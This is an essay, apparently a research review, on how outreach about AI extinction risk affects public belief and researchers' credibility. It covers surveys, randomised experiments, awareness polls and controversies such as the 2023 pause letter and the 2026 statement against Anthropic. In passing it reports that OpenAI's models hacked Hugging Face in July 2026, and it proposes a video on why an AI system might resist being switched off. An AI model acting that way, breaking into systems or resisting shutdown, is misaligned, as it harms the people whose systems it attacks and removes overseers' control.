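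The size of the change is less certain than that average suggests. The form offered seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so someone whose private estimate went from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points. Dropout could also affect the average, since 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first form have no matching second one, and some may have left because the talk didn't convince them. Comparing the 40 people's first answers with everyone else's would show whether they had started out more sceptical.

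Attendees also became surer of their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale for the whole group and 0.8 for newcomers, who shifted most. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs, but newcomers would also become surer if they had heard a persuasive speaker and didn't yet know the best replies. Kestin did raise counterarguments, but no opponent spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though their version didn't ask them to assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. Neither form tested understanding, so a higher estimate is not evidence that attendees understood the subject better.

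The organisers of such an event could measure the talk's effect better, at almost no cost, by randomly choosing half the audience to answer the risk question before the talk and asking the other half afterwards. Each person would answer only once, so nobody could adjust a second answer to fit the first. If more people want tickets than there are seats, the organisers could allocate the seats by lottery and also survey the people who miss out.

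Asking people to judge how much their own views have changed gives even weaker evidence. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk and asked how reading it had affected their concern. Seventy-nine per cent said their concern had increased, which Wilson took as confirmation that influencing people's views is "highly tractable". But Wilson had no earlier answers to compare these with, and the question's wording encouraged people to report an effect. Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives. The pilot also found no significant difference between the effects of the four texts, so it could not show which argument worked best.

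### Experiments that compare groups

A better study came from an Oxford master's student who posts as Johanna. For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, one emphasised promising work on reducing them, and one moved from fear to hope.

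The frightening article raised the perceived risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". However, readers found this article less credible, which limited its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they thought regulation would work, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. Support for a pause in AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article.

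These results fit those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose extinction headlines also made readers somewhat more inclined to believe in the risk. Short texts can change stated beliefs modestly, at least for the next few minutes. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory also noted that she used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

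Experts may be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students in AI. He randomly assigned them to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. They rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. One reader complained that a warning extrapolated "naively from a graph".

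That does not establish that the warnings failed, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. A simple comparison of two groups that small would usually miss any difference of less than about one point on a five-point scale. One point is several times the shift that Hoes and Gilardi found. Field thinks skeptics may be unfamiliar with safety research more than they disagree with it. In his survey, 15% of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Teaching the concept might change minds, but the gap could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the term.

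No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to watch an AI safety video or documentary and compared them with a control group. The Observatory found that its videos raised estimates of extinction risk by 4.8 points more than its articles did, but the videos and articles had different content. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared political messages in the two formats in two large randomised experiments. People who saw a video were more likely to believe that the event it showed had happened, but the video was only slightly more persuasive than the text. Funders who pay for an animated film because they believe films persuade should want that belief tested on AI safety material.

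### The awareness series

The Existential Risk Observatory has also tracked Americans' awareness of AI risk before they are shown any material. It asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts them as aware if they mention AI. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest result.

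| Date | Named AI | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | The American part of the ten surveys of 50 |
| April 2023 | 12% | 350, in seven surveys of 50 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 300, according to the Observatory |
| December 2025 | 24% | 300 |
| August 2026 | 34% | 300 |

The Observatory gives 300 as the sample size for the whole series, but its earlier post shows that the April 2023 figure came from 350 people. The sample size for the last survey, in December 2025, is clearer because Otto, who wrote it up for the Observatory, also reported 300.

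The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. This gives 2.5 points for the 24% and 2.7 for the 34%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.7 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 7.2 points. The ten-point rise is therefore probably real, but its true size could be from about three to 17 points.

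The Observatory also claims in its headline that "the curve is steepening". This is much less certain, as the Observatory acknowledges in the post. The share grew by 0.45 percentage points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. The difference is 0.8 points, with a margin of error of 1.1 points if the 2024 survey also had 300 respondents, so growth may not have accelerated.

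These margins assume a random sample of Americans. The Observatory recruits people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and one commenter warned that its users are unusually liberal and educated. If that bias stays constant, the trend could be right even though each percentage is off. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

The answers are also an imprecise measure of awareness. A respondent who writes "robots" may be counted as aware but be thinking of a film. Respondents who take the danger from AI seriously may also be counted as unaware because they filled all three spaces with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

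The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults nearly the same question in the summer of 2024. After it weighted the answers to match the population, 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. The campaign group PauseAI lists a British figure of 19% from the Observatory. Differences in samples, dates or coding rules could explain the gap, but it is as large as the American rise that made the headline.

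Listing AI as an option in a poll makes more people choose it. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Rethink Priorities, about 17% of Britons picked "AI/robots" from a list. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people don't think of the danger until they see it listed, while others think of it but don't mention it for fear of looking silly. The difference would matter to an outreach team, because the second group doesn't need the danger explained.

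### What else happened between the surveys

Advocacy is only one possible cause of the rise in awareness between December 2025 and August 2026. FLI's advertising campaign began in February, and other groups were paying creators. AI systems also became more capable, and in July OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The Observatory does not mention the campaigns and guesses that the increase came from faster AI progress and from what it calls the "rogue AI summer", with its press coverage.

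Even the hacking incident may have reached fewer people than its coverage suggests. Engagious held its last focus groups on 13 and 20 August, about a month after the attack, and most participants had not heard of it. The groups were too small to rule out a large effect on the public, but they are a reason not to treat the incident as the obvious explanation.

Larger polls show that some worries were growing before July. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of American adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March 2025. Opinion was already changing when any campaign launched in early 2026 began.

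General unease hardly changed over the same period. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in late June 2026. The second survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the earlier figure also has a margin of error, so there may have been no change. FLI's advertisements had been running for about four months by the time of the second survey. They did not produce a large rise in this measure, though they may have changed what people worried about or prevented a fall in concern.

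The Pew survey ended before the hacking incident, while the Observatory's last survey came after it. The two also measure different things, since a person can be uneasy about chatbots at work without connecting AI to extinction. Such mismatches are common. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* says that long-running, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, and that most surveys cover only one point in time.

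Search data could fill some of the gaps between polls. Google publishes the relative popularity of search terms by week and region, so a campaign could check whether searches for "superintelligence" rose more in cities where it advertised than in similar cities where it didn't. A national rise would be no more informative than a national poll, because news coverage could also have caused it. Searches are evidence only of curiosity, so a brief spike would not contradict Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that years of messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation.

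### Evidence on action and lasting effects

The clearest evidence of action is the more than 2,000 emails that viewers sent to lawmakers through ControlAI's tool after the Siliconversations video. A control group would add little, because almost none of those viewers would otherwise have used the tool that week. The count doesn't show whether lawmakers read the emails. A funder could find out more by asking a sample of legislative offices what they received and whether anyone discussed it.

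Experiments usually measure what people intend to do rather than what they do. Readers of Johanna's frightening and hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk about AI risk in the next six months, but she did not contact them afterwards to find out whether they had. Social Change Lab improved on this by offering participants a real petition to sign.

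The only evidence that outreach affects careers is testimonials, such as those of three people who told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos. They may be right, but people who were already interested in AI can't easily tell what they would have done without the videos. Abramovitch was also asking people around the AI safety world, so he could not hear from viewers who considered the career and chose another.

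Nobody seems to know how long the effects on belief last. In its 2023 summary, the Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it did not contact its own participants again. Field lists the same gap among his study's limitations. If half of the effect persists, a shift of 0.25 points on a five-point scale would shrink to 0.125 points, which most of these studies are too small to detect.

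Education researchers have shown how to follow people up. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compares people who discussed their misconceptions with an AI tutor, people who had a neutral conversation with one, and people who read a textbook. All three groups took the same 16-question survey before the session, straight after it, ten days later and two months later. The reported dropout implies that each group started with 125 people. After two months, 20% of the neutral conversation group had dropped out, compared with 11% of the tutor group and 8% of the textbook group.

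Uneven dropout can create a false effect if, for example, the least persuadable people leave one group but stay in another. The researchers checked that the people who left had started with much the same beliefs as those who stayed. This check was sensible, but it pooled the three groups, so it could have missed differences between them in who left.

### A study a funder could run

Suppose a funder has paid for a 12-minute video on why an AI system might resist being switched off. A study of whether the video changes minds should begin a week before anyone watches it, with a short survey on several public issues so that the questions about AI don't stand out. A computer then randomly assigns each person to watch either the AI video or one of equal length on another scientific subject.

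Immediately afterwards, both groups take a quiz. One question might ask why a system could resist being switched off, with three possible answers: engineers designed it to, it fears death, or it needs to keep running to reach its goal. Researchers could use the answers to tell whether viewers had understood the video or had just become more frightened. Both groups also rate statements about AI risk and get a link to a tool for writing to their representative on any subject. Each participant gets a personal code so that researchers can count messages about AI without reading the rest.

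A month later, the researchers invite everyone to another general survey under a different title. Participants name dangers unprompted, rank political issues and rate the earlier statements again.

Rating scales are safer than probabilities as the main measure of belief. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a report on a 2023 poll, warns that people who answer in probabilities may not fully understand what the numbers imply. Two of the surveys already mentioned illustrate this. In one, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. In the other, by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate for extinction from AI alone was about 15%.

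The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold of significance on a rating scale, each group needs about 15.7 × (s/d)² people, where s is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the answers and d is the difference between the groups. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about what Field found on his five-point scale, and uses the equivalent formula for percentages. The starting levels for naming and ranking AI come from the Observatory and Jain, and the others are guesses.

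| Measure | Control group | Viewers | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, same day | 3.0 | 3.25 | 360 |
| Average rating a month later, if half the effect lasts | 3.0 | 3.125 | 1,450 |
| Name AI unprompted | 34% | 39% | 1,450 |
| Rank AI among their top two issues | 6% | 9% | 1,200 |
| Write to a representative about AI | 1% | 2.5% | 1,200 |

When the expected effect halves, the study needs four times as many people. If 20% drop out, as in the worst group of the tutoring study, the researchers should recruit about 1,800 per group, or 3,600 in total, which is much more than usual. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a planned experiment listed in an American register of social science trials, has 250 people in each main group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 points on the same scale but not one of an eighth of a point.

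The larger study would still cost less than many videos. Wilson paid about $1.57 per person for a survey lasting a few minutes. At four times that rate for the main session and the same rate for the follow-up, a study of 3,600 people would cost about $28,000, excluding the short opening survey and staff time. That is about a sixth of what 80,000 Hours spent on its second video. A further 1,800 people could read the script instead of watching the film, which would show whether the film was worth its extra cost.

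The funder should have the researchers register their main measures and analysis before the study starts, and agree to publish the result either way. Somebody other than the video's makers should analyse the data and include everyone the computer assigned to the video, even those who stopped watching, because excluding bored viewers would make any video look better.

An experiment with paid participants measures how a video affects people who see it, but not how many people would choose to watch it. To find that out, organisations can experiment on their own audiences. When 80,000 Hours sent its first AI in Context video to its 500,000 newsletter readers, it could have randomly left out 50,000 of them for three months and compared how many in each group applied for its careers advice. If 0.2% of readers normally apply in that time, a comparison of that size would probably detect a rise to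 0.26%. Most readers would not open the email or watch the video, so to produce that rise, the video would need a much larger effect on those who did. The only drawback would be that a tenth of the list had to wait three months for the video.

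## Keeping research credible while campaigning on it

A video can pass a randomised test and still do damage if viewers later stop trusting the researchers whose work it used. The risk is greatest for organisations that campaign on research they do or fund themselves. FLI pays for research and wants superintelligence prohibited, and CAIS does research and wants a global slowdown. The case against combining the two roles has three premises:

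1. Research persuades people partly because they believe the researchers have no stake in the answer.
2. When the same people or funders campaign, audiences suspect that they chose the conclusion first.
3. The trust they lose is worth more than the attention they gain.

Anyone who accepts all three should want researchers to leave campaigning to others. Climate scientists have argued for years about whether researchers should campaign, and researchers have run experiments on the question.

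### Experiments on scientists who take sides

In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues asked 1,235 American adults to judge a fictional climate scientist. Each person read a short biography and one of six posts promoting an interview he gave to the Associated Press. Some posts only gave information, and others called for action. Readers found him about as credible when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power stations as when he reported a finding. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

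*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reviews another experiment in which credibility depended on the policy recommended. Climate scientists who wrote opinion articles suggesting education campaigns gained credibility compared with those who only gave information. The advantage disappeared when they recommended regulation. The Engagious focus groups supported compulsory incident reports whether or not they feared catastrophe. An AI researcher who backs such reports may therefore risk less credibility than one who backs a ban.

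Taking sides between political parties looks more dangerous. In an experiment on more than 4,000 Americans, published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* and scientists in general less, and fewer of them asked for *Nature*'s articles on vaccines when Zhang offered them. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and neither side changed its view of the candidates much.

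Thürmer and colleagues studied activism, meaning protests and campaigns rather than policy advice through ordinary channels. In their first study, 491 Americans each read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures and spoke to the media. Readers thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical but just as persuasive. The researchers put the effect at 0.15 standard deviations. If the differences between each person's two ratings follow a normal curve, about 56 people in 100 would rate the activist lower and 44 higher.

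The second study, which was preregistered and had 636 participants, compared a scientist who took part in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. Participants again trusted the activist less, and this time they also trusted the activist's whole field somewhat less.

The effect in the first study may have been larger because the activist's profile also said that the scientist saw no strong divide between research and activism. A reader could object to that without objecting to rallies. Researchers who campaign could instead explain how they keep their results independent of what they campaign for.

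Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, seem to contradict this. They randomly assigned 2,856 Americans to read about either a legal march or civil disobedience against oil and gas drilling. An environmental scientist joined the protest, endorsed it, or was not mentioned, leaving only ordinary citizens protesting. Readers found the scientist no less credible for joining the protest than for endorsing it, and trust in environmental scientists in general held up too.

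The results conflict less than they seem to. Thürmer and colleagues point out that Dablander and colleagues' experiment did not include a scientist who stayed out of the protest altogether. The experiment could show that a scientist who already supports a protest in public loses little credibility by joining it, but not how much credibility a scientist loses by publicly supporting it in the first place.

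None of these experiments used AI researchers, and there are reasons to expect different results with them. Many work for the companies whose products they study, or take money from donors who have invested in those companies, so audiences may suspect their motives even before they campaign. Experts also disagree about extinction from AI far more than climate scientists disagree about warming, so a doubtful reader can more easily find an expert who shares those doubts. But concern about AI is, for now, less partisan than concern about the climate, so calling for a policy may not yet mark a researcher as belonging to one political side.

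An outreach group could replace some of this guesswork with a survey of 1,500 people. Each person would read one of three versions of a profile of an AI safety researcher, who reports a finding, calls for incident reports or calls for a prohibition. With 500 people reading each version, the survey would probably detect a difference of 0.18 standard deviations between two versions. It would cost about $2,400 at the $1.57 per person that Wilson paid for his short pilot.

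### Whether attention makes up for lost trust

These experiments cannot settle the third premise, because every participant has to read the text. A real protest or open letter also attracts people who would otherwise have heard nothing, and reaching them is the main reason to organise one.

Campaigning can increase a researcher's own influence while reducing that of the field as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher reaches 10,000 people a year, and that campaigning doubles this audience but makes each listener 10% less likely to be persuaded. The effect is the same as reaching 18,000 people without the loss of persuasiveness, a gain of 8,000. If colleagues in the same field reach a million people between them, and the campaign makes those people 1% less likely to be persuaded, the colleagues lose the equivalent of 10,000 listeners, which is more than the researcher gained.

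The answer depends mostly on the small percentage of lost credibility that spreads to each colleague. Thürmer et al. found this kind of spillover for civil disobedience and Zhang found it among Trump supporters, but Dablander et al. found none. Campaigners also have a reason to ignore the spillover, because they get all the new attention while their colleagues bear most of the loss.

The benefit is uncertain too. In the experiment by Dablander and colleagues, a scientist's support for the protest did not increase readers' opposition to drilling or their support for the activists. Thürmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students worried more about climate change after reading an article by a scientist who protested, but those students leaned left and already supported environmental action.

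### Credibility with colleagues and politicians

*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates the public's trust in scientists from their colleagues' trust because the public judges scientists partly by their apparent motives, while colleagues can check the work. A scientist could keep the public's trust while losing that of the people who review papers and advise reporters. According to *The role of gender in peer-group perceptions of climate scientists’ media statements*, many climate scientists who think advocacy is important avoid it because they lack training or expect it to damage their reputation.

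AI researchers objected to extinction warnings as soon as the warnings reached the news. In 2023, VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* quoted several of them. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, called existential risk "a fringe topic". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said reporters often presented existential threats as fact. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University blamed a "savior complex" in Silicon Valley. Campaigners can address Riedl's complaint by saying which claims rest on experiments and which are forecasts. Better evidence may not change Cho's mind, because his complaint is about character.

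Politicians often expect the people who brief them to want something, and ask whose side they are on. AI safety groups have had trouble with that question. According to Transformer, a former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Distrust from both sides gives these groups some protection against becoming one party's cause, but does little to win them votes.

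Events can quickly change how willing politicians are to listen to campaigners. Jacob Coxon's posts on leaving Anthropic drew responses from lawmakers in both parties, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). In an interview that Zvi quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI said that at least six members of Congress dropped in on a meeting he had planned with one. Their interest suggests that politicians will listen to a known campaigner when the news seems to support his warnings. It doesn't show that they trust him, since they may have come because their voters were asking questions.

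### The 2023 pause letter

FLI published its letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed, along with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. FLI did not verify every name at first, and the early list included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said he had not signed.

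The letter cited research to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, one of the papers it cited, was written by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. It covers bias in language models, their environmental impact, and people's tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell did not think it showed that AI was becoming too intelligent. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited FLI's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut agreed with parts of the letter but objected to how it used her work. She had argued that AI could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

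Max Tegmark, FLI's president at the time, replied that citing a paper meant only that its authors supported that sentence, and that people should take both present and future risks seriously. He was right about how citations normally work, but some of the researchers disputed the sentence itself, and readers who see a footnote on a petition will probably assume that the researchers it cites support the petition. FLI could have avoided the dispute by sending them the sentence before publication, as a careful writer of public summaries would.

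OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", though he had a commercial interest in saying so. Two months later he signed CAIS's 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which has no technical detail. CAIS gained signatures from the heads of leading AI companies by asking them for almost nothing. Fortune (2023) noted the irony of Altman signing, and that the newer statement had dropped the contentious request for a pause.

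The laboratories did not pause, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that they went on to build systems substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing. Whatever his motives, this damaged the letter's credibility, because critics had already said that he wanted to slow down his competitors. A campaign cannot control what its signatories do later, but it can ask them before they sign whether they plan to start a competing business.

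FLI's opponents still use the letter against it. In November 2026, Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece, called the letter "infamous" and said FLI had written it in haste when AI was rudimentary. The letter also gave journalists a reason to interview safety researchers, and CAIS's statement might have attracted less attention without it. There is no good way to weigh that benefit against the complaints, so the letter's supporters and opponents can both still claim to have been right.

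### Labels, blame and money in 2026

Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call people who work on AI safety "doomers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the funds accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that would hurt its competitors.

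Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant what they said. Zvi reaches the same conclusion because AI companies discourage employees from discussing extinction, which would be strange if the warnings were advertising. His argument is weaker than he thinks, because a company can want its chief executive to warn about AI and its engineers to stay quiet. But some employees have quit over the danger, which marketing would not explain.

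A sincere warning can still help the company that gives it. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) cites experts who thought both companies were using warnings to shape future rules and win public favour while they prepared to sell shares. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for years. Advocacy groups therefore have to show that a warning is true without relying on the standing of the executive who gave it. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. If his supporters come to see concern about AI as disloyal, researchers could face the reaction Zhang found even if they endorse nobody.

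Merve Hickok complains that money has polarised the field, and says policymakers now treat AI safety as something to either embrace or push back against. Daniel Kokotajlo has nearly the opposite fear, that many people in AI safety are so close to AI companies that they are "too reticent to propose solutions that would hurt" them.

Both could be right, because a donor can make a field look partisan to outsiders and also make its members reluctant to criticise a company in which the donor has invested. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the most influential donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. Gebru made a broader version of the complaint in an earlier article that VentureBeat cites, arguing that billionaires' money had shaped the field's priorities in ways that harmed marginalised people. These concerns give readers a reason to ask who paid for a finding, but they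 don't show that the finding is wrong.

#### The April attack

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others in the industry blamed the language of "doomers". There is some evidence of a connection. The Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Transformer, he reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public chat server, and police reportedly found a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives.

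PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. The suspect's thirty-four messages in two years amount to fewer than two a month, and posting on an open server doesn't make someone a member of the organisation. Many people have read or heard the same argument without hurting anybody. Police arrested two other people for shooting at the house within 48 hours, who reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

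The blame still has some basis. If a campaigner says that a few named people are about to kill everyone and gives no lawful way to stop them, a listener could conclude that violence is justified. A careful campaign would direct its demands at laws and institutions, give people something useful to do, and moderate any forum it runs. It should not have to stop describing a danger it believes in. Transformer also found that some of the strongest approval of the attack came from Instagram and Reddit users outside the AI safety world, who may have been moved more by anger at rich executives than by any theory about superintelligence.

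### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners declared that the company was "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns of the dangers of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

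The first list had about 90 signatories, including Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jason Van Beek of FLI, Soares of MIRI, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and three leaders from PauseAI's organisations. It also included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind much of AI safety. Dossier calls the group "prominent AI doomers" and calls Anthropic the most "doomery" company in the industry. Readers can learn very little about what any of them believes from a label that covers Anthropic, its critics and Verdon.

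Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) sets out three charges that CAIS made when it announced the statement. The charges are about Anthropic's conduct, so evidence for them has to come from documents. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) rightly notes that the statement is not a technical test of Anthropic's models.

| Charge | Support for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
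| Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it | CAIS quotes Anthropic as claiming that its faster development is "strengthening our leadership position" | Anthropic could believe both that the race is dangerous and that a careful company should lead it |
| It "quietly weakened" its safety pledges | In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own | It published the new policy, so the change was not very quiet |
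| It lobbied for self-serving regulation | CAIS says it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills | The statement does not name a bill |

Tegmark told The National that anyone considering buying Anthropic shares should think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones" (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). This warning goes well beyond the three charges. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

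#### Who organised it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has described its part in two ways. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that it "joined" a coalition, while its newsletter, *AISN #86*, says that it led the statement. The statement's website doesn't name an organiser, though both contact addresses belong to CAIS. An organisation that accuses a company of misleading branding should be especially clear about its role.

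CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, had another interest to declare. Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025) reported that in October 2025 he was advising Musk's xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, for $1 a year, and the data company Scale AI for $12 a year. He also praised Musk for taking safety more seriously than other AI executives. The token salary makes a financial motive unlikely, but a reader might still want to know about the relationship. The website lists only his post at CAIS. If he was still advising xAI in November 2026, it should have listed that role too.

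FLI has a different problem, because three of its leaders have now publicly condemned Anthropic, a company it grades twice a year. Four months earlier, FLI's AI Safety Index had given Anthropic a C+, the highest score of nine companies. Both judgments can be right, since the best company in a dangerous industry may still be unsafe. But if Anthropic's grade falls next time, the company could blame FLI's hostility, and competitors could put a rise down to embarrassment. FLI should state in the next edition whether any member of its grading panel signed, and keep the signatories out of decisions about how to weigh the scores.

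#### The claim about fear of losing money

CAIS says in its newsletter that Anthropic has escaped criticism partly because safety researchers and organisations are afraid of losing funding or jobs. It doesn't name anyone who stayed silent for this reason. It also says that Anthropic's leadership "is roughly" the only funder of AI safety work. That is untrue of FLI, whose money comes mostly from Vitalik Buterin's donation. CAIS itself got more than 90% of its funding in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz financed, according to VentureBeat.

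Still, the fear is plausible, and it may grow. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the share sale, according to CAIS, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Many small organisations will hope for some of that money.

The list of signatories can't show how common the fear is, because people who are afraid to sign don't appear on it. Three of FLI's leaders signed even though Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, sits on FLI's board. But FLI has a large endowment, and a group that needs a new grant every year is in a weaker position. Better evidence would come from anonymously surveying safety organisations on whether they had ever softened or withheld criticism of a company because of a funder, and comparing groups that depend on Anthropic's investors with groups that don't.

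### Whether publicity speeds up AI

Some people in AI safety long avoided publicity because they feared it would start a race. Publicity would speed up AI only if a warning convinced someone that AI will be immensely powerful, and that person then decided to build it first and added money or talent that the field would not otherwise have had.

Worry about AI risk has several times been followed by the founding of another company building the technology. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. In 2021, people who thought OpenAI was going in the wrong direction left to found Anthropic, promising to be more careful, and donors who cared about safety invested in it. Musk signed FLI's letter and announced xAI the same year.

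It is hard to say how much faster AI has advanced as a result. Language models turned out to be commercially valuable, so other people would probably have built them, although OpenAI and Anthropic may well have made this happen sooner. The argument against addressing the public is also weaker because Musk and the founders of these companies had, or could raise, enough money to start an AI laboratory, unlike most viewers of a SciShow episode. Private warnings to technology billionaires, which the field preferred for years, were therefore more likely to start a race than a mass campaign is.

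Publicity may now have the opposite effect. Coxon posted on a Tuesday in September 2026. By Saturday, Amodei had called for companies to slow development, Altman had agreed, and OpenAI had put off selling shares until 2027 over safety concerns. Coxon's post was not the only cause, since OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. The companies may also not follow through. Two months later, Anthropic completed its record share sale, which will pay for a lot of computing power.

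Warnings about AI can still advertise it if they describe its power but leave out the reasons nobody can control it. Campaigners can reduce that risk by explaining why the first company to build superintelligence may not be able to use it. Viewers who understand this have less reason to want their own country or company to build it first.

### What silence costs

*What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* argues that failing to speak up could damage science as much as advocacy does, especially when scientists judge a threat to be extreme. If a disaster follows, people will ask why the experts who expected it said nothing. The paper also warns against "crying wolf", citing a study of climate change and biodiversity that the media exaggerated some 20 years ago. The exaggeration drew attention to a neglected threat but could also have undermined trust in the warning.

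Silence also affects who the public hears from. Zvi reports that Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of AI companies about extinction, but found mostly former ones because the companies discourage current staff from talking. Coxon spoke out only as he was leaving. If independent researchers stay quiet too, most warnings will come from chief executives, who have a financial interest in selling shares.

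Researchers can speak publicly about their work without becoming campaigners. *Controversy matters* describes a continuum, proposed by the researcher Simon Donner, from objective statements of fact to statements that rest heavily on values. A safety researcher might publish a finding, explain it on a podcast, tell a legislature what each of several policies would achieve, or call for one of them. The risk to credibility probably increases with each step, so researchers who are worried about their reputation could stop before calling for a particular policy.

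Surveys cited by Thürmer and colleagues found that 51% of Americans want scientists to take an active part in policy debates. The figure was 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans, so a researcher who needs a conservative audience has more reason to be careful about joining them.

### Safeguards

One way to keep research credible is to have one organisation do the research and another campaign on it. The International AI Safety Report comes close to this because it makes no policy recommendations, while Yoshua Bengio, who leads it, has signed FLI's pause letter and its superintelligence statement in his own name. This works only if readers distinguish the report from its chair, and opponents have good reason to conflate the two. Organisations also look less separate if they share a building, a board member or a main funder.

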